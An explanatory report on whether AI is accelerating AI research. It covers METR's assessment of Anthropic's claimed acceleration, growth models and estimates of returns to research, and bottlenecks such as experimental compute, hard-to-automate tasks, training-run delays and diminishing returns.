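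Bot Mutiny lists other details relevant to METR's independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the relevant period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions might cause it to lose access to companies in future. Halfway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

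The episode also showed that a company's public account can differ from its private one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It considered a higher value plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

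The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that a company team must judge whether progress is, or will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

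### Could something else explain the acceleration?

More compute is the obvious alternative. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

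software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means the rate at which developers find better methods, and labour includes the work of both people and AI. If AI multiplies labour by four and research compute stays on its earlier trend, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If the company also raises research compute to four times the trend, progress becomes four times as fast, and the additional compute accounts for almost half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

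Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more chips, because researchers who can test more ideas can use more chips. Counting the additional compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In one sense AI deserves some credit for the additional compute too, since the company would have had less reason to buy the chips without AI's help. But if the chips were unavailable, much of the acceleration would disappear, so the distinction matters for whether the acceleration could become self-sustaining.

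New training methods are another possible explanation. Epoch AI attributes the earlier acceleration, which began in 2024, to reasoning models. But these models appeared in September 2024, well within METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't by itself explain why progress sped up after October 2025. Later improvements in reinforcement learning might. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It believes that AI explains most of the faster pace a year later, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgment.

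The apparent acceleration could also be a single jump rather than a change of trend. On Anthropic's index, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year when Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, a level the trend would have reached about five months later. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, was only one point above the trend. The public models alone could suggest that Mythos was an exception, but unreleased models continued the faster pace, which makes this less likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

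METR also considered whether Anthropic had been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. This is hard to rule out with data from only one company and a 19-month baseline. A slow baseline, more hiring, more compute for experiments and better methods could each explain part of a 1.9-fold acceleration, so AI might account for much less than 80% of it.

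### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, its effect on researchers must be larger than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that progress depends on both training compute and better methods, and AI researchers speed up only the methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth in effective compute. For total growth to double while compute grows at its old pace, the contribution from methods has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total, so methods must improve three times as fast.

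Finding methods in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experimental compute stays on trend, labour has to increase ninefold (three squared). Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the first step and gets a range of fourfold to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers then need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's best guess for the present uplift is about tenfold, though substantially more or less is plausible.

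Cotra points out that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the Slack polls. The match is weak evidence, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If Tadepalli is right that experimental compute grew along with labour, a threefold increase in each would be enough to make methods improve three times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A threefold increase is much closer to the 2.1-fold to 2.8-fold gain implied by the code figures from the spring.

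A tenfold uplift would also require AI to help with far more than coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, that work would have to go five times as fast even if coding took no time. Anthropic's agents still spend much of their time waiting for human input, and its median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

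## When would self-improvement keep accelerating?

AI could double the pace of progress once without making it speed up any further. For acceleration to continue with the same chips and staff, each improvement in AI has to add more to research than the next improvement demands, and improvements tend to get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model the balance between these two effects with an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

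dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, meaning everything except the chips, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research done by people and AI. The exponent λ measures how much additional research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the rate of improvement, but researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. It was clearly positive in the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, including chips and crops.

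Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If the research workforce stays the same, growth slows down as A rises. Full automation changes this, because better software also enlarges the workforce. When a model needs half as much compute to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

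A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. This matches the threshold in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where p is now 1 + λ − β and exceeds 1 whenever r does.

### Three cases in numbers

Suppose A currently doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

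| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 0.70 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.40 and 1.01 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 123% | 100% | 76% |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 10.3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 23.8 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Total for nine doublings | 107 months | 40.5 months | 17.3 months |

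The last column uses Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, averaged across three subfields of AI research. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The doubling times in that column add up to a finite number, even if there are infinitely many of them:

4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + ... = 4.5 / (1 − 2^(−0.39)) ≈ 19.0 months

The exact sum is slightly under 19 months, so the equation predicts nine doublings in the first 17 months and infinitely many in the next seven weeks. It must stop being accurate before those seven weeks end. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much software can improve before that happens.

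Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because some work is duplicated, and the original calculation's value of 1.40 is well above that. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, compared with 17 months in the original calculation.

With r at 0.7, progress continues, but nine doublings take nearly nine years. Automation could still make AI progress much faster for a while. The table starts from today's pace, but a company that suddenly had millions of artificial researchers would probably see an immediate jump in speed. If r is below 1, that extra speed gradually disappears.

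### Estimating r

The equation also shows how to estimate r from historical data. If efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, E^λ/A^β must have stayed constant, which means that A rose in proportion to E^r. Therefore

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles twice in the time research effort takes to double once, r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares efficiency gains in several fields with the growth in the number of human researchers. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition and every 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota. For language models, Eth and Davidson used a doubling time of six months, a compromise between estimates of about eight months for training and about four for running models.

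The values in the last column above come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield. Chan and colleagues point out that this measure depends on where the researcher draws each subfield's boundaries. If important contributions came from a neighbouring field that grew faster or slower, the estimate of r will be wrong.

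*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these estimates alongside others, including those from a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical evidence for limited experimental compute, which lowers r, and for artificial researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which raises it.

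| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, after adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and others, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

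Most of the central values are above 1, but only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The table omits Ho and Whitfill's third subfield, which has the widest of their ranges, from 0.38 to 2.71.

The estimates also share some biases. All of them come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they may count as software progress some gains that required bigger training runs, such as those from the switch to transformers. That would make r too high for a world where compute stays fixed. But most estimates omit improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better use of tools, which would make r too low. They also mostly measure how much compute it takes to train a model, although the number of artificial researchers depends on how much it takes to run one.

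Whether progress accelerates can depend solely on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies 2.4-fold, which makes r slightly more than 1 and implies that progress accelerates. If compute for experiments also counts as research effort, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.8, which implies that progress slows down. Tadepalli leaves this compute out of the main estimate because the model covers only research labour, but both choices are defensible.

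### A test for partly automated research

The condition that r exceeds 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also applies while people still do much of it. They multiply three numbers:

1. the return to research, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles
2. the proportional rise in research effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
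3. the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1. For the return to research, they use 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third number at 6.5, from the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute. The condition is then

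1 × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

so each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. In other words, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Since the return to research is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research effort to arrive as quickly, and AI has to supply that increase within those 4.5 points.

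Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the record since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assumed that AI had no effect on researchers' productivity at the start of this period and had quadrupled it by the end, a figure based on Anthropic's survey of its staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, so the fourfold increase amounts to 9% per point, well below the threshold.

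Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably below 9% per point. A twofold increase, the upper end of what METR found in a survey of technical workers, would give 4.4%. An increase in researchers' productivity also overstates the increase in research effort, because research needs compute as well as labour. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value has been rising. If most of the increase came with the last few points, a company could already be near the threshold.

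Applying the same test to METR's November findings gives a similar result. Anthropic's best models would have gained about 26 points in the year after October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier pace of about 13.6 points a year. Research effort would have had to grow more than 35-fold in that year to reach 15% per point. Cotra's best guess for the total uplift is about tenfold, which would be only 9% per point even if all of it came in that one year. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index may not have exactly the same scale as Epoch AI's.

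The 15% threshold depends on an uncertain estimate of the return to research. If the return were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and the record since 2025 would just meet it. With the chess estimate of 0.83, the threshold would be nearly 19%. These estimates aren't strictly interchangeable, because Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort, while the other studies count only people. But the return to research is uncertain enough that a different estimate could reverse the conclusion.

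### Speeding up without taking off

A feedback loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still make a large difference. With 9% per point, the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three numbers is about 0.56. Suppose people improve an algorithm. The better AI that results contributes enough research to bring a further 56% of that improvement, which in turn brings 56% of 56%, and so on. The total is

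1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

times the original improvement. AI could thus more than double the pace of algorithmic progress, as long as companies kept adding staff and chips. If they stopped, progress would slow down. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast because of AI without any self-sustaining acceleration.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same distinction with a reproduction number, similar to the number of new infections each case of a disease causes. It measures how much an improvement in AI helps later research relative to how much harder later improvements become. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. For the fully automated research that Chan and colleagues model, this number equals r.

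In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and compute speed up progress but don't change the reproduction number, so rapid progress is not evidence that the number exceeds 1. Slow progress doesn't rule this out either, because when the number is just above 1, the effects grow so slowly at first that outsiders could not tell the process from ordinary progress.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies gets a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An assessment of a single company, like METR's of Anthropic, could miss this effect.

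A loop can also pass the test for a while and then fail it. Cunningham and colleagues expect these temporary growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of model development than others. For example, if two processes each use half the compute for training and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total by at most half.

### Capability and efficiency

The basic equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

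Self-improvement keeps accelerating only if both efficiency and capability improve. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, but the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same compute across all of them. Each kind of progress has its own return, which works like r, and both returns have to exceed 1. In the long run, the lower return determines how progress develops.

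Tadepalli's efficiency return is the value of 1.07 in the table of estimates. The capability return is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons in three steps:

1. Among METR's tasks that took people more than four hours, the amount of work in still longer tasks falls off at a regular rate. If AI research has the same mix of task lengths, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that only people could do before.
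2. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for about 46% of that growth.
3. When fewer tasks need people, the same researchers can concentrate on them, which raises the maximum rate of research. Halving the human share of the work raises that maximum about sixfold.

Together, these steps give a capability return of 3.45, far above 1. The first step rests on little data, since only 15 of the tasks with measured times took people more than four hours. But the lowest value Tadepalli considers plausible for that step would still give a capability return of about 1.4. METR has since reported a shorter doubling time, which would raise the capability return but hardly affect the outcome, because efficiency has the weaker return.

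To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1, and in 80%, efficiency had the lower return. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from sparse historical data. The model also leaves out experimental compute and AI with better research judgment than any person. Including them would push the result in opposite directions.

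The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli averaged four published estimates that disagree widely, giving the most weight to one based on the falling price of running open models. That estimate alone would give an efficiency return of 1.36, while the one that counts only improvements that help equally at every scale would give 0.1. Whether self-improvement keeps accelerating could therefore depend on whether scale-dependent methods would keep delivering gains with fixed compute.

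### How much progress in how little time?

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would follow if AI took over all AI research while compute stayed constant. They assume that a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much research labour. Three numbers then determine the outcome:

- The initial jump in the pace of software progress is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. It is much smaller than 900-fold because compute for experiments doesn't grow and researchers get in one another's way.
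- The value of r at the start is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits. At the recent pace of overall AI progress, that would take 6 to 16 years.

The first range draws partly on a survey of only five AI researchers, and Davidson and Houlden call the third partly guesswork. They found these probabilities:

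| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year's worth" here means a year of recent progress from compute and software combined. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of that progress, so three years' worth from software alone would require six years of ordinary software progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They think progress 30 times as fast for a whole year would need a fundamentally new kind of AI.

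The initial jump matters more to these results than the later acceleration. Chan and colleagues' calculation uses a higher r than Davidson and Houlden's median but has no initial jump, and it produces only about 1.4 years of ordinary software progress in its first 12 months. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. With a limit of 10^11, the middle of their range, the pace would peak after about six doublings. Software would still improve quickly for a long time afterwards, but at a declining pace.

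According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that accelerating self-improvement would improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves out possible pauses for safety checks, which would slow progress, and growth in compute, which would speed it up. A company with rapidly improving AI would probably earn or raise more money and buy more chips.

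### How long does a round of improvement take?

The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per year. If it improves continuously, it becomes infinite after one year. If improvements instead take effect only once a year, each year's gain is the square of A at the start of that year, so A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

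Improvement can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If successive generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth generation taking 12/n months, the total time grows without limit and A stays finite at every date. Ord proves that the only other condition is that A grows without a ceiling, so the gain per generation can even get smaller.

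Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are short, such as an agent rewriting the software that manages its tools and memory, but these cover only a small part of AI development and would probably soon run out of improvements. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly happen in several phases. AI first shortens the generation time, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles at a high but constant percentage rate, provided each generation still improves AI by the same proportion. Finally, progress levels off near some limit on intelligence, hardware or data.

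A minimum generation time would change Chan and colleagues' forecast. If no generation could take less than a month and each one doubled A, their calculation would hold for the first six doublings. After that, A would double once a month, about 4.5 times as fast as today, and would never reach the tenfold pace they calculated. Larger improvements per generation would raise this limit, to nine times today's pace if each generation quadrupled A.

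Burtsev's model, which includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on research, leads to a similar limit. However much research a company does, the effects of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.39 and a three-month cycle, an advantage would grow by at most 39% every three months and take at least six months to double. A company that cut its cycle to one month could double the same advantage in just over two months.

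## What could hold back AI systems that improve AI?

AI research needs chips for experiments, and it includes tasks that machines can't yet do and steps that take months. The growth equations leave out these limits and treat research as a single quantity that rises whenever AI gets better. Researchers may also use up the easy improvements, and companies or governments may choose to slow down. A shortage of training data threatens AI research less than it threatens most other fields, because agents can test many of their own ideas.

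### Experiments

Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs, and most of the rest for such experiments.

This estimate relies on figures that OpenAI showed investors and on outsiders' guesses about the size of each training run, but other companies seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the stock-market filings of two smaller Chinese companies to estimate that final runs made up 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

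If AI multiplied the amount of research labour by 100 while the compute for experiments stayed the same, the effect would depend on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can largely replace each other, as when careful planning replaces some trial and error. Complements have to grow together, which is why a company with one taxi gains little from a hundredth driver.

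Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per employee. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort, with equal weights for compute (K) and labour (L), is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With fixed compute, the formula gives these increases in research effort:

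| Labour multiplied by | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | none |
| 100 | 35-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold | none |
| 1,000 | 330-fold | 32-fold | 1.998-fold | none |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this response, Whitfill and Wu calculated a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

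Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with the number of near-full-scale experiments in place of the amount of compute, because a test may be informative only if the test model is not much smaller than the leading models, which keep growing. They calculated how many such experiments each company could run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

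If labour and compute are substitutes, progress can accelerate with fixed compute when r, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1 and labour and compute have equal weights, r has to exceed 2, counting both as research effort. If they are complements, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help.

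The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile, since σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

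In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson counts limited compute among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Davidson, Chan and colleagues reply that researchers could learn more from small experiments, run experiments that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. However, more efficient algorithms are not enough if tests have to be near full scale, because they improve the test models and the leading models by the same factor. Learning to predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size would help greatly, but only once. To sustain an acceleration, these predictions would have to keep improving as AI improves.

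Choosing better experiments can also save compute. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, pictures possible inventions as points on a landscape, where height represents how well each one works. If the heights are random, a cleverer researcher has no advantage, because the only way to find a high point is to test more points. If the landscape has structure, each test also provides information about untested points, so a cleverer researcher needs fewer tests.

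In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of the same experimental compute than human experts did, which suggests that AI research has a good deal of structure that better judgment can exploit. At least on those tasks, better judgment replaced some experiments. The results weaken the objection that limited compute will hold back AI systems when experiments are informative at a small scale, but they don't show whether judgment can replace tests near the scale of the leading models.

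Chan and colleagues also argue that more researchers must matter a great deal, because AI progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many. They are probably right about the slowdown, but it would also happen if labour and compute were complements. With σ at 0.5, a tenth of the labour would cut research effort by 82%, while ten times the labour would raise it by only 82%.

Artificial researchers need compute to run, so they also compete with experiments for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI apparently considered the agents' work more valuable than other uses of those chips.

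Companies kept buying more compute during the speed-ups of 2026, so those speed-ups don't show what happens when compute stays fixed. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the effect of compute directly by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

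### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, and AI learns to do 80 of those days' work instantly. People still have to do the other 20 days' work, so the project goes only five times as fast. Making the AI even more capable at the tasks it already does would not help. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

where a is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster than people it does that work.

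| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6-fold | 5-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 95% | 6.9-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

An AI that does 80% of research instantly makes the whole process only five times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20%. An AI that does 90% at ten times human speed helps slightly more. The limit rises if AI keeps taking over more of the work. If the part that needs people halves every year, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up doubles every year. But if AI never learns the last 5%, research can never go more than 20 times as fast.

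This example assumes that every project needs all of its tasks in fixed amounts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a separate factor, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. Bottlenecks are weaker when researchers can replace some of the other work with more automated work, for example by running an experiment instead of arguing about what it would show.

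Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite these bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

In his 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the hard part of improving AI is the messy work with data. Researchers look through examples, develop intuitions and sometimes start a large training run on little more than a hunch. While developing the Tülu 3 model, Lambert's team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's math. Lambert calls this a lucky find that no AI agent could have reached by steadily improving a score.

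A commenter on the essay replied that forecasts of very large speed-ups already take this work into account. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI that fully automates programming makes research only about five times as fast. The larger speed-ups come from later systems that are better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. So the disagreement is mainly about how long it would take to get from the first kind of system to the second.

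Events in 2026 somewhat weakened the objection. By August, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and models had made mathematical discoveries that Lambert's essay gave little reason to expect. But computers can check mathematical proofs, and much of AI research has no similar test. Models perform near chance when choosing between research proposals, which suggests that judging untested ideas could be among the last tasks to be automated.

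### Steps that take time

Some work takes a long time no matter how many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important example, since they can last three months or more. If a new generation of AI takes six months to develop, and the main training run takes three of those months, making the other three months of research instantaneous would only double the number of generations per year.

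Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly training an existing model further, which takes less time than starting again. More efficient methods also shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency triples, a three-month run could take one month. But a company that does this gives up the better model that three months of training with the new methods would have produced. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either workaround can shorten the delay.

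Shorter steps would not be enough if research can't use millions of workers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process several times.

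The usual growth equations allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a limit set by what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research and combining the results. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use at once. If a company had 20 million artificial researchers but could coordinate only 100,000, the other 19.9 million would mostly repeat work.

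What happens after full automation then depends on how fast the limit rises:

| Growth of the limit | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as available research effort | The usual equations hold, and progress accelerates if r is above 1 |
| Slower than research effort but faster than the technology itself | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

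An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed inputs. An r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

Trammell expects copies of a model to be much easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make an AI team more varied than any human team, but current copies are much less varied.

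OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that about 10,000 agents can work successfully on one problem. It doesn't show how much longer 1,000 agents would have taken, and, unlike much AI research, a mathematical proof doesn't require waiting for training runs. Trammell proposes a more informative test: give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The returns to very large teams of AI researchers have barely been studied, even though most forecasts of an explosion depend on them.

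### Running out of easy gains

Automated research could also slow down because agents soon find everything they are capable of finding. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, if slowly. A robot is cheaper and faster but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

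apples left = h × e^(−pH − qA) + (1 − h) × e^(−pH)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on human and AI research, and p and q are how quickly each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and the robot can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the robot can reach 60% of the apples and people have already picked 90% at every height. The robot can pick 60% of the remaining 10%, which leaves 4% of the original apples. A second robot adds nothing, however long it works. People then go on picking at the same percentage rate as before. In this analogy, AI moves progress forward once without permanently changing its pace, whereas the equations for self-improvement assume that better AI keeps research going faster.

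The model also implies that even if an agent can match a person's week of work on a problem, running it again will not produce a second week's worth. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that in March 2026, agents could advance well-studied optimization problems as far as a skilled person could in one week to one month.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking.

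A public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as quickly as possible provides similar evidence. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, an optimizer invented by people during the contest, reduced it by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two AI-assisted entries saved about 1% each with standard programming techniques. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because Muon came early, when large gains were still available.

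Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) also cites sharply diminishing returns and estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation implies that less than a doubling would be enough, though the loop would have to strengthen more than that if Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI helps them.

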